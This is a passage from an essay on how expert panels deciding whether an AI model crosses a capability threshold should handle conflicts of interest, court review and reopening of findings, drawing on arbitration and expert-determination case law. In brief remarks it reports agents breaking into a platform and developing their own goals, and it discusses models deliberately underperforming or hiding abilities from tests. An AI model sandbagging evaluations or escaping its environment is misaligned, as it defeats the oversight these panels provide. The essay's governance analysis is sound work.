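The UK Supreme Court examined arbitrators' duty to disclose in *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020). After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, Halliburton claimed on an insurance policy with Chubb. The High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison to chair the tribunal. He later accepted appointments in two more arbitrations about the same disaster, one of them at Chubb's request, and didn't tell Halliburton. Chubb, unlike Halliburton, might have learned from one case how he was thinking about the other.

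The Supreme Court held that Rokison should have disclosed the appointments, but it did not remove him, because the law on disclosure had been unclear, he had gained no secret benefit, and a fair observer would not have seen a real possibility of bias. The Arbitration Act 2025 has since made disclosure a statutory duty. The same problem could arise in AI if an expert examined a model for a developer and its investor, then again for the developer and an insurer. The developer could see how she reasoned the first time and prepare its evidence for the second accordingly.

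*Cofely v Bingham* (2016) grew out of the dispute over the list of 13 names. Anthony Bingham had awarded Eurocom £1.6 million as adjudicator, and Eurocom's representative worked for a consultancy called Knowles. Cofely was in arbitration against Knowles, also before Bingham. It read the judgment and asked how often Bingham and Knowles had worked together. Over three years, 25 of Bingham's 137 appointments as arbitrator or adjudicator (18%) had involved Knowles, as a party or as a party's representative. Those appointments brought in about 25% of his income from such work, roughly £285,000 out of £1.15 million.

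Bingham insisted that there was no conflict and aggressively questioned Cofely's side about its concerns. Mr Justice Hamblen found grounds to remove Bingham for apparent bias, based on both the figures and Bingham's reaction. Most of the appointments had formally come from nominating bodies, but a consultancy that could influence nominations could also stop sending him work.

A standing AI panel is meant to assess the same developer repeatedly, so a limit on repeat appointments would defeat its purpose. Members are much less tempted to favor a developer in the hope of repeat work if they serve fixed terms and the parties share the fees.

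The International Bar Association (IBA) *Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration*, revised in 2024, sort arbitrators' ties into coloured lists. The guidelines are not law, but arbitrators use them widely. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| IBA list | Effect | Example from arbitration | A similar tie in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | The arbitrator can't serve, even if everyone agrees | A director of one of the parties | The developer's head of safety |
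| Waivable red | The arbitrator can serve only if all parties know and expressly agree | A shareholder in a privately held party | A former employee who kept some shares |
| Orange | The arbitrator discloses, and the parties may object | Two or more appointments by the same party in three years | A tester whom the developer has hired twice |
| Green | No need to disclose | A general legal opinion in a journal article | A paper on how well AI can hack |

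Under the guidelines, a party normally loses the right to object if it doesn't do so within 30 days of a disclosure, but a determination that takes 28 days needs a much shorter limit. The list of waivable conflicts also needs changing, because two companies can reasonably accept a shareholder as arbitrator when only their own money is at stake, but a developer and its investor shouldn't be able to waive a conflict on behalf of people a wrong finding might harm.

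### How the EU treats an expert's ties

Article 10 of the European Commission's rules for the AI Act's scientific panel bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. Without that condition, the rule would exclude anyone who subscribes to a chatbot, because a subscription is a contract with a provider. Members must also declare any interest that compromises their independence or could reasonably be seen to do so, including relevant circumstances of close family. The Commission publishes the declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

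The draft barred experts from having financial or other interests in a provider, according to ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*. Article 10 as adopted has no such ban, so a member who owns shares in a developer has to declare them but does not automatically have to sell them. It also sets no waiting period for people who have just left a developer.

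*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers experts who evaluate a model for the European Commission. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had contracts over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, which raise the same worry about repeat work as *Cofely*.

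None of these ties disqualifies an expert automatically. A developer can object, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the developer "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. Proving this is much harder than showing a real possibility of bias. The high standard protects evaluations from tactical objections, but it could also keep in place an expert whom outsiders have good reason to distrust.

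The AI Office is working on a scoring system for a different group, the evaluators that developers hire themselves. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excludes the scientific panel and the Commission's own experts from this work. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes a July workshop at which the AI Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts were broadly positive but raised some concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

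Independence can be scored because it comes in degrees. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a developer is freer to criticise that developer than one that gets 60%. But adding scores for different criteria can hide a serious problem. Suppose one evaluator gets 10 out of 10 for skill and 2 for financial independence, and another gets 6 for each. Both total 12, even though the first might go bankrupt if the developer stopped hiring it. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent a high score for skill from making up for a very low score for independence.

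### The dispute over the UN's panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI cannot make binding decisions, but people have still argued about its members' ties. On 21 September 2026, the panel released a brief on how agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four days later, Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

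The United Nations had already said that members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. The two accounts are compatible, since disclosing a tie doesn't remove it, and acknowledging a conflict doesn't mean admitting that it changed a finding. But the public could see too little. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, had complained that the panel's first report included no declarations of members' interests. The report named the funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture.

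The September brief, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives little sign of favouring OpenAI. It concludes that OpenAI's incident involved neglect of basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A donor could still have influenced the brief, because a donor may invest in a developer and also want governments to worry about AI. To judge such a tie, outsiders would need to know how much the donor gave, to whom, and whether they still have a stake in the developer.

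The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. They include Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). A panel of 40 that summarises research can probably cope with four such members, especially as their employers are public knowledge, but even one would be too many on a panel of three with binding votes.

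Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a committee review them confidentially. They favour publishing each member's interests. Such disclosures can be brief. Two short notes in their own article disclose that Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and that the publisher has received money from the Omidyar Network.

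### Which ties should count?

The rules below apply to a small panel whose binding decision affects the public. "Party" means the developer or anyone else bound by the contract. Disclosing a tie gives the parties and the appointing body a chance to object, and the panel should publish the disclosure with its finding.

| Tie | While it lasts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or consulting fees from a party | Bar | Bar for 12 months, then disclose for two years |
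| Shares or options in a party | Bar | Disclose for 12 months |
| Research grant from a party | Bar if it pays the expert or much of her team; otherwise disclose | Disclose for three years |
| Computing credits from a party | Disclose; bar if her research depends on them | Disclose for 12 months |
| Job talks with a party | Bar | Disclose for 12 months |
| Job with a competitor, or shares in one | Bar | Disclose for three years |
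| Funder with a stake in a party | Disclose; bar if it provides most of her income | Disclose for 12 months |
| Public views on AI risk | Ignore general views; bar if she has prejudged this model | The same |

An employee of the developer should be disqualified because she would be judging her colleagues' work, and her decision might affect her own bonus. Consulting fees create a similar problem. The parties also pay the expert for the determination, so they should fix that fee in advance and pay it whatever the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, opposes any payment that depends on the findings. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company.

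Owning shares in the developer should disqualify an expert. Suppose she owns $200,000 of them, and a finding that delays a release would lower their price by 5%. Reporting that finding would cost her $10,000. Former employees often keep shares, so leaving the company may not end their interest in it. The ban should also cover shares held by close family, because giving the shares to a sister wouldn't remove the conflict. A small holding through a broad index fund is too trivial to matter.

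**Grants and computing credits.** A professor whose students depend on a developer's grant may worry about its renewal. Free computing can have the same effect, because some AI research is impossible without it. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft for focusing on formal contracts and overlooking research funding and access to computing. But banning everyone who has ever received credits would exclude many academics for little benefit. A grant to another department at the same university is also usually harmless. Computing that the contract provides for the panel's tests creates no conflict, as long as the developer can't withdraw it.

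A past job can leave an expert with loyalty or a grudge, but a future job is more worrying because the developer can still refuse to give it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, for asking only whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. METR could correctly answer "No" to that question for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so the problem was the checklist, not METR's candour. He contrasts the checklist with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

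A competitor gains when a panel restricts a developer's model, so the competitor's employees and shareholders shouldn't vote. AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in an evaluator but, according to Bak-Coleman, doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling one. He points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and that Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. A small investment doesn't prove that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but if Goodfire sat on a binding panel, OpenAI would be entitled to know the investment's size and purpose.

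If a philanthropist owns part of a developer and also funds an evaluator's research, an unwelcome finding could hurt the evaluator's funder financially. This is a weaker conflict than being paid by the developer, because the donor may not follow the evaluator's work or may have given the money unconditionally. AI safety also has few large funders, so barring everyone with such a tie would exclude many good experts. Disclosure is enough unless the expert could hardly continue their research without that donor.

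General views about AI should not disqualify an expert, although developers would like to exclude people who have warned about it and their critics would like to exclude people who have dismissed the warnings. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) distinguishes a conflict, where someone stands to gain materially, from a sincerely held view, which it suggests balancing against other views. An expert who wrote that AI will transform hacking can still count how many systems a model broke into. But she should not sit on the panel if she has already said publicly that the model under review is over the threshold, because that is the question the panel has to answer. The appointing body should also avoid choosing three people who share a strong view, even if none of them has a conflict.

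### Would anyone competent be left?

Suppose only 20 people can properly test whether an AI model can escape a browser sandbox. Six work for AI developers, four left a developer within the past year, and three still own shares in a developer they used to work for. Barring them all would leave seven, some of whom will be busy. The three shareholders could sell their shares, which would bring the number back to ten, but a panel may still have to replace a very good expert with a less skilled one.

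Disqualifying an expert with a tie to the developer can reduce a panel's accuracy less than it seems. Suppose a panel of three decides by majority, and two of its members are independent and each right 80% of the time. The best candidate for the third seat is just as accurate but has a tie to the developer, and the best candidate without a tie is right 70% of the time. The panel would miss 13.6% of models over the threshold with the less accurate candidate, and 10.4% with the more accurate one if her tie had no effect. But if the tie led her to vote "under" every time, the panel would catch a model over the threshold only when both other members were right, and it would miss 36%.

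Let *q* be the probability that the tie controls her vote in this way. The panel with the stronger candidate then misses

10.4% + *q* × (36% − 10.4%),

which exceeds 13.6% when *q* is more than one in eight. On these numbers, the appointing body should turn her away if it thinks the risk is any higher than that. An employee probably exceeds it and someone who once received a small grant probably doesn't, although nobody can measure *q* precisely. If the only replacement were guessing, the panel would miss 20%, and the cut-off would rise to three in eight.

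**Waiting periods** can start short and grow longer as the field matures. Because experience at a developer can be an asset, Uuk proposes a transition until 2 August 2028, during which past jobs would not disqualify the Commission's evaluators. After that, a conflict with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert, and the Commission would consider ties to the developer under evaluation for another two years. The EMA already restricts people who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. Exempting someone who left the developer last week, even temporarily, seems too generous for a binding decision about a dangerous model, but the exemption could reasonably cover people from companies with no stake in the result.

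Uuk would also bar evaluators from joining any AI provider for 12 months after their appointment. This addresses the risk that a developer might offer a job in return for a favourable finding, but it could deter good candidates. An expert who earns $200,000 and is offered $800,000 by a developer would lose $600,000 by waiting a year. A private contract could limit the ban to the developer she judged and its direct competitors, and provide a retainer during the wait.

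**Recusal** lets a panel use someone's knowledge without giving her a vote. Bak-Coleman describes rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology under which a panelist with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a main committee without direct ties to industry or government, but allows up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. A developer's former engineer could explain to a capability panel how the company's test tools work, then leave before the members write down their probabilities.

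Public or pooled funding would let more people work on evaluation without depending on a single developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and help fund them. A common fund prevents one developer from cutting off an evaluator that displeases it, but the developers could still do so together if their association controlled the money. Developers should commit to fixed payments for several years, and an outside body should decide who receives the money. Governments could fund the work instead, but experts who depend on government grants would have a conflict if the government were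 a party or wanted access to the model.

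## When should a court set an expert's decision aside?

Three well-chosen experts with no conflicts of interest can still get the answer wrong. English courts normally hold the parties to an expert's decision even if it is wrong, as long as the expert answered the question the parties asked.

The leading case is *Jones v Sherwood Services plc* (1992). Accountants had determined a company's sales in order to value its shares, and gave no reasons for their figure. When one party challenged it, Lord Justice Dillon looked first at what the parties had asked the experts to do, then at the kind of mistake alleged. Either party can ignore the result if an expert values the wrong number of shares, values shares in the wrong company, or values machinery himself after the parties told him to hire a specialist. But these accountants had done "precisely what they were asked to do", so their figure stood.

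Older cases had let a court undo a determination if a mistake affected the result. Lord Denning gave the reason for the change in an earlier case, where he said that parties who agree to accept an expert's answer must also accept her mistakes. Their agreement does not cover an answer to a different question from the one they gave her.

If an AI panel misjudges whether a server counts as "hardened", its decision still binds the parties. But a court should set the decision aside if the panel tested September's version of a model when the contract specified October's, just as it would if an expert hired to value shares in one company had valued shares in another.

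### The better test that didn't count

In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the expert's result was not binding because the expert had used a different test from the one in the contract, even though it was a better one. Petrotrade had sold Veba gasoil, a fuel similar to diesel, under a contract that allowed a density of at most 0.876 kilograms per litre, measured by a method called D1298. An independent inspector would test the cargo at Antwerp in the way customary there, and the result would be final except for fraud or manifest error.

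The inspector, Caleb Brett, reported a density of 0.8750, just inside the limit. Veba resold the gasoil to the Lebanese oil ministry on similar terms, but tests on arrival put the density above the limit. Veba sued Petrotrade and argued that the certificate was not binding because Caleb Brett had used a different method, the electronic D4052.

Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2010) reports that both sides accepted that D4052 was more accurate, that inspectors at Antwerp customarily used it, and that the samples would also have passed under D1298. Petrotrade asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial, and the Court of Appeal refused. The judges saw no point in naming a method unless the inspector had to use it, and held that Antwerp's customs applied only where the contract had not specified a procedure. The certificate no longer prevented Veba from pursuing its claim, but Veba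 still had to prove that the gasoil was too dense.

The High Court's *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd* (2005) sets out how the judges in *Veba* defined a material departure. Lord Justice Simon Brown, with one colleague agreeing, counted any departure as material unless it obviously could make no difference to either party. Lord Justice Dyson would have asked whether the parties would reasonably have regarded the departure as enough to invalidate the result.

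Anthony Bingham, the adjudicator in the Eurocom case, wrote in *Building* that almost anyone in commerce would "fall about laughing" at the *Veba* ruling, since the test method the expert used, D4052, was ten times more accurate than the one the contract specified. But under the strict rule, the court doesn't have to work out what would have happened if the expert had followed instructions. The parties in *Veba* agreed on that, but in most cases they would need a second technical dispute to settle it.

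In *Shell UK Ltd et al v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999), the High Court had already treated an expert's use of an almost equivalent software program as a material departure.

An expert can also depart from instructions by doing too little. In *Shafi v Rutherford* (2014), an expert valuing a share in a dental practice noticed that its accounts treated some leases wrongly. He thought correcting the accounts was outside his remit, so he used the faulty figures. The Court of Appeal held that the corrections were part of his job and ordered a new determination by a different expert, according to Clyde & Co's *Setting Aside An Expert Determination* (2014).

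### Replacing an outdated benchmark

AI benchmarks go out of date much faster than methods of measuring density. Suppose a contract names a set of 100 hacking tasks and a pass mark of 50. By the time a dispute arises, the answers have leaked, so the panel writes 100 new tasks. The model solves 30, so the panel finds that it has not crossed the threshold. An investor who wanted the opposite finding can argue that the panel used the wrong test. Under *Veba*, showing that the new tasks were better would not help the panel.

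The investor would also have a stronger complaint than Veba had. Both density methods give an answer in kilograms per litre, so a limit of 0.876 means the same under either. Two sets of hacking tasks have no common unit, and a score of 50 on one may be equivalent to 35 on the other. If the panel changes the tasks but keeps the pass mark, it may also change the threshold. The panel could check this by running both sets on several older models that never saw the leaked answers. If the models that solve about 50 of the old tasks solve about 35 of the new ones, 35 is a comparable pass mark.

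If the parties informally agree on a new test during the dispute, the agreement may not be binding. In a 2019 Court of Appeal case, an expert had to value some land, and both sides' valuers signed a statement that the valuation date would be the day he issued his determination. According to Wilberforce Chambers' *Great Dunmow Estates Limited v Crest Nicholson Operations Ltd & Ors* (2019), their agreement had no contractual effect, because the contract ruled out informal changes and the statement did not meet its requirements. An email in which the developer's and investor's engineers approve a new benchmark could fail for the same reason.

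The contract should therefore give the panel the power to change the test. A clause could read:

> (1) The panel shall use the tests in Schedule 2, with the current version of any software they require. (2) If the panel considers that a listed test no longer reliably measures the ability in Schedule 1, it may adapt or replace that test without the parties' consent. (3) The panel shall first tell the parties why, describe the new test and its pass mark, and allow three days for comments. (4) The new test must measure the same ability, and its pass mark must be as close in difficulty to the old one as the panel can reasonably make it. (5) A test the panel chooses under this clause is part of its instructions. A failure to follow item (3) invalidates a finding only if that failure could have changed the result.

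Paragraph 1 deals with the problem in the Shell case, because the software around a model may change every week. Paragraph 3 lets a party point out a flaw in the test before the panel uses it, though the panel should describe the tasks without revealing them. The last sentence relaxes the *Veba* rule for minor procedural slips, but it doesn't excuse a panel that tests a different ability, because that would change what the parties agreed to measure.

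### Fraud, bias and missing reasons

A court can also set aside a determination that results from fraud or from collusion between the expert and a party. Under current conflict-of-interest law, partiality normally means actual bias. Judges are reluctant to add further grounds that the parties left out. In *Owen Pell v Bindi*, the losing party argued that the contract had an implied term making a biased or grossly mistaken decision ineffective. Building's *Don’t use an independent expert to resolve a dispute* reports that the judge refused to imply this term because it would undermine the purpose of the agreement.

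Clyde & Co says that if the contract requires reasons and the expert gives inadequate ones, the court can order the expert to provide adequate reasons. The determination can therefore often stand once the expert provides them. CMS Law-Now's *The Court's power to review expert determinations* (2008) advises parties who want the right to question the expert about the decision to include it in the contract.

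A certificate must also give a definite answer. If the contract asks whether a model has crossed a threshold and the panel's final answer is that this "cannot be ruled out", the losing party could argue that the panel has decided nothing. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a probability cut-off.

### West Ham's shares and manifest error

Many contracts let a court correct an expert's manifest error, but *WH Holding v London Stadium* shows how little this adds. West Ham United plays at London's Olympic stadium under an agreement with the company that controls the stadium, then called E20. The agreement gave E20 part of the gains if the club's shareholders sold shares at a high enough price, based on a threshold of £125 million. This was meant to prevent embarrassment if the owners made a fortune after the club moved into a publicly funded stadium.

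In November 2021, a Czech investor acquired a 27% stake in the club's parent company, WH Holding. According to Solicitors Journal's *WH Holding Limited v London Stadium LLP*, the investor bought 187 existing shares for about £25.8 million and paid £18 million for an option to buy another 1,022. Both sides agreed that the share purchase alone required a payment of about £2.5 million to E20. E20 wanted another £3.6 million because it regarded the purchase and the option as a single transaction. WH Holding regarded the option as a separate transaction that fell below the threshold.

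The agreement made an expert's determination final unless it contained a manifest error. The expert, barrister Terence Mowschenson KC, sided with E20 on 12 February 2023. WH Holding went to the High Court, where the deputy judge, Paul Mitchell KC, found two manifest errors in January 2025. In his view, the expert had combined the two parts of the deal without any basis in the agreement and had blended calculation methods that were meant as alternatives. Mondaq quotes him as saying that avoiding these errors required only "applying the words of the Agreement and doing the mathematics".

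On 23 February 2026, the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision, according to CMS's *VAR*. An error is manifest only if, after a limited investigation, it is so obvious that it leaves no room for a difference of opinion, and it must also be obviously capable of affecting the determination. Lord Justice Phillips accepted that WH Holding's interpretation had real force and might be the better one. But the expert's interpretation was at least arguably sensible, so it was not manifestly wrong, and WH Holding owed about £6.1 million in total.

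Hanke (2026) explains in *Manifesting grounds for challenge* that the court applies the test by first deciding whether there was an error, and only then whether the error was manifest. The court may hear full argument at an ordinary trial, so "limited investigation" does not guarantee a short case.

Soon afterwards, the High Court did find a manifest error in *Nawaz-Khan v UAP* (2026), a dispute over accounts after a company sale. The expert had ignored the obvious meaning of a clause and done a calculation that the judge called irrational and arithmetically incorrect.

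The West Ham case suggests that a manifest error clause may not produce quick corrections. Three judges disagreed with a fourth about whether an error was obvious, and it took three years to return to the expert's original answer. By then, an AI developer might have replaced the disputed model many times.

### How Delaware treats experts

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and the Amazon commitment letter sends disputes about Amazon's investment in OpenAI to the Delaware Court of Chancery. Delaware courts, like English courts, distinguish expert determination from arbitration. One survey found that 24 US states keep the distinction, 22 have lost it, and the rest are unclear.

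In *Penton v Informa* (2018), a Delaware Court of Chancery case, the buyer and seller of a business disagreed about whether Ernst & Young, the accountants who were to settle the price, could consider evidence from outside the contract. An arbitrator could have settled this question, but the court held that an expert cannot, so a judge must interpret the contract that gives the expert her powers.

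The opinion also discusses a 1910 US Supreme Court case in which engineers valued a waterworks that the city of Omaha had agreed to buy. The engineers examined the water company's books without a city representative present, which would have been misconduct in an arbitration. The Supreme Court let their valuation stand because it found no evidence of actual bad faith. Delaware's approach therefore gives experts considerable freedom in how they investigate, but less in deciding what the contract means.

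The Delaware Supreme Court's *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (2023) shows why this matters when the "expert" belongs to one side. Jason Terrell, a former director of a drug company, believed he had options on about a million shares under two early agreements. The company argued that a clause in a third agreement had cancelled them, which would have left him with options on 14,285 shares. The third agreement gave disputes about its interpretation to a committee of the company's own board, whose decision would be "final and binding". The committee agreed with the company without giving reasons, and a judge dismissed Terrell's case seven days later.

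The Supreme Court accepted that the committee could interpret the agreement first, but held that the judge should have reviewed the committee's legal conclusions before dismissing the case. The company had conceded during the appeal that, on its argument, no court could correct the committee even if the committee ignored clear Delaware law. *Terrell* suggests that if a developer's own committee had contractual authority to decide what "many" hacked systems means, a Delaware court could still examine its interpretation.

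The wording of a contract can change which rules apply, but the label it gives a decision does not always settle the matter. In August 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that an accountant could decide accounting questions but not legal ones, even though the contract called his decision an "arbitration award", according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Decision Drawing Line Between Expert and Arbitrator* (2026). An AI contract should state which court will hear a challenge, whether the panel may interpret the threshold, and how closely a judge may review the panel's interpretation.

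### Which grounds should an AI contract keep?

An AI contract needs most of the existing grounds, but it can adapt them and say what happens after a successful challenge.

| Ground | Example for an AI panel | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Material departure | The panel tests the wrong version of the model | Keep it, but let the panel update tests and tools |
| Fraud or collusion | The developer supplies a copy it has trained to fail | Keep it without a time limit, and include deceiving an honest panel |
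| Partiality | A member hides job talks with the developer | Use the apparent bias test for ties that an expert hid or acquired later |
| Missing reasons | The panel announces its answer but not the tests it used | Give it seven days to supply them |
| Uncertain answer | The final report gives only a range from 5% to 40% | Make the panel give one estimate and apply the cut-off |
| Manifest error | The panel counts five successes as four | Let the panel correct slips within three days, then allow a challenge |

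A model may deliberately underperform when tested without its developer knowing. The panel would then reach a false finding through something very like deception, even though no party had committed fraud. The contract should therefore let the panel reopen the finding regardless of who was to blame.

Manifest error should cover mistakes in arithmetic or copying, and mixed-up test results. The parties could exclude disagreements about wording from this definition, as Hanke suggests contracts can, and ask a court for a quick ruling on ambiguous words before testing starts. Otherwise a party could bring a case like West Ham's over any disputed word.

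The greatest danger comes after a court sets a finding aside, because this normally leaves open whether the model crossed the threshold. If a developer overturned a finding of "crossed" because the panel had missed a deadline for sharing its results, it might claim to be free to release the model, although nobody had shown it was safe. The contract should therefore restore the standstill until a panel makes a valid finding. The developer would then have good reason to challenge a finding it thought was wrong, but would gain nothing from proving a harmless procedural mistake.

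**Should the panel have to give reasons?** Commercial parties sometimes prefer an expert to give no reasons, because that is cheaper and makes the decision harder to attack. The accountants in the Jones case gave none, which made any mistake hard to identify, while West Ham's expert gave reasons that judges examined over three years. But an AI developer needs to know which ability put its model over the threshold before it can choose safeguards, and the next panel needs to know which tests worked.

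The panel should have to give reasons for its decision. It should identify the model version, tests, tools and results, explain how it interpreted any disputed wording, and give each member's probability that the model has crossed the threshold. It can put dangerous details in a confidential annex for the parties' cleared advisers and any reviewing court. Some losing parties will use the reasons to find grounds for a challenge, but allowing challenges only on narrow grounds limits the damage better than keeping the reasons secret.

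### Why finality is worth a good deal

The parties pay an expert to end a dispute, and that money is largely wasted if the loser can easily reopen it in court. In a 1974 grain case quoted in *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc*, Lord Justice Cairns warned that a court "should not lightly relieve" a party from a binding certificate.

Finality also protects safety. A frontier developer will often have more money for lawyers than anyone else in the dispute. If the grounds for review were broad, it could challenge every unwelcome finding, exhaust the experts and press for a weaker settlement. Even an honest challenge would require the panel to explain sensitive hacking methods to more people, and the judge would probably know less about those methods than the experts.

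Developers need finality too. A company that has built the required safeguards and received permission to open its model to customers can't easily plan if its investor may reopen the decision whenever a new paper appears. Banks and hospitals that start relying on the model would also suffer if they lost access to it a month later. It is reasonable to accept some wrong findings to avoid these problems, as it is with turbines.

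The argument is strongest for decisions about money, where the companies bear the cost of a mistake themselves. It is weaker when a wrong finding of "not crossed" would let a developer publish a model's weights.

### Should both answers be equally final?

Findings of "crossed" and "not crossed" should have different legal effects, because a re-test can end the restrictions that follow a wrong "crossed" finding, but the developer can't take back weights it published after a wrong "not crossed" finding.

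A finding of "crossed" should stay in force during any challenge. The developer could have it overturned on the grounds in the table or ask for a re-test after changing the model. A finding of "not crossed" should be final for payments and other purely commercial matters. It should permit reversible steps, such as access through an interface, but remain open to correction on safety grounds.

Some fuel contracts make a determination final for one purpose but not for others. BP's standard terms, as described in *Septo Trading Inc v Tintrade Ltd* (2021), make a quality certificate conclusive "for invoicing purposes" but leave the buyer free to bring a claim about quality. The parties in that case had also agreed elsewhere that the certificate would bind them, without limiting this to invoices, and their dispute reached the Court of Appeal. An AI contract that limits finality in this way should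 state both the finality and its limits in one place.

Someone with a reason to challenge a wrong finding of "not crossed" must also have the right to do so. The developer will welcome that finding, and an investor may want the model on sale as soon as possible. If nobody else can object, the finding will stand even if everyone involved suspects it is wrong. English law lets the parties to a contract give an outsider the right to enforce one of its terms, so they could give this right to a safety institute or another named body. People harmed by the model could still sue the developer, since the contract doesn't bind them.

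### When new evidence appears

The AIC case shows what can happen when an expert learns that a certificate may be wrong. In 1996, AIC bought petrol whose vapour pressure was not allowed to exceed 9.0 pounds per square inch (psi). The inspection company ITS used the wrong test method and certified the pressure as 8.22 psi. AIC resold the cargo to a buyer in New York, where tests on samples from the ship gave results between 9.11 and 9.56 psi.

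ITS then quietly re-tested samples it had kept, using the type of machine the specified method required, and calculated an average of 9.33. The next day, an ITS manager told AIC that it was "impossible to go back into any of the samples" and that ITS stood by the certificate. AIC fought the buyer in the Swiss courts for years and was eventually ordered to pay it about $1.22 million plus interest and costs.

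ITS argued that an inspector's task ends when the certificate is published, as an arbitrator's does with an award. The High Court disagreed. If a later review casts enough doubt on the results, an inspector must promptly send the customers a written correction. In 2006, in *AIC Ltd v ITS Testing Services (UK) Ltd (‘the Kriti Palm’)*, the Court of Appeal rejected a finding that ITS had committed deceit but held that AIC could make out a case of deliberate concealment.

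An AI panel should have the same duty to speak up. If a member discovers in June that a broken tool spoiled the tests in March, she should tell the parties and the body with the right to object within a few days, even if the contract calls the finding final.

Techniques discovered after the decision are harder to deal with. Suppose the panel tested a model properly in March, and in May a researcher finds a prompt that makes it much better at hacking. The panel made no mistake, but the model had the ability all along. An AI finding depends on its date, as the land valuation in the Great Dunmow case did. The remit should state whether the panel is judging what people could do with the model using the tools available in March, or what they will probably be able to do with it over the next year.

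The contract also needs to set a minimum strength for new evidence. The model that solved 43 of 100 tasks had about an 8% chance of being over the threshold, just below the 10% cut-off. To update that estimate, the panel multiplies the odds, 8 to 92, by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the model is over the threshold than if it is under. Evidence that is only 1.3 times more likely, which a party could find almost every week, would raise the odds to 10.4 to 92, or about 10.2%, and put the estimate above the cut-off.

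If the contract required evidence at least three times likelier if the decision was wrong than if it was right, the odds of an error would become 24 to 92, or about 21%, and the panel would have a much better reason to reopen the case. When a model's weights are about to become public, even weak evidence should justify another look, because the panel won't get a second chance. The panel should also combine weak pieces of evidence that point the same way. Three independent results that are each 1.5 times likelier if the decision was wrong are together about 3.4 times likelier.

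### A second panel or a judge?

Judges are well placed to decide whether the panel answered the agreed question, whether a member hid a conflict of interest, and what an ambiguous clause means. They can decide narrow issues quickly, as in *Macob*. But a judge can't break into ten computer systems to see whether the panel missed something, so a second panel would be a better check for technical errors.

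In the earlier example, a panel of three independent experts, each right 80% of the time, missed 10.4% of models over the threshold. If two such panels both had to clear a model, they would miss 1.1%. But they would also wrongly restrict 19.7% of models under the threshold, up from 10.4% with one panel.

These figures assume that the panels make independent mistakes. If one model in ten hides its ability from every standard test, a single panel misses 13.1% of models over the threshold, and two panels using those tests still miss about 10.1%. The second panel should therefore choose its own tests and start before it sees the first panel's probabilities. It should still get the raw logs, since it might spot a fault in them.

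Experts are also scarce. If only seven people have the skills and no conflicts of interest, a first panel of three leaves four, and some of them will be busy. Examining every model twice would soon overwork them. It makes most sense to require a second examination before a developer publishes weights or takes another irreversible step. In other cases, a party could ask for a second panel only if it identified a specific technical error that could have changed the first panel's answer. The party should pay for the review if there was no such error, though a public-interest body with little money may need an exemption.

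A party may also claim that the first panel both misread the contract and ran the test incorrectly. The court should first decide what the contract means, if it can do so quickly, so that the second panel doesn't repeat a month of work under the wrong definition. The existing restrictions should continue in the meantime.

### Can the loser sue the experts?

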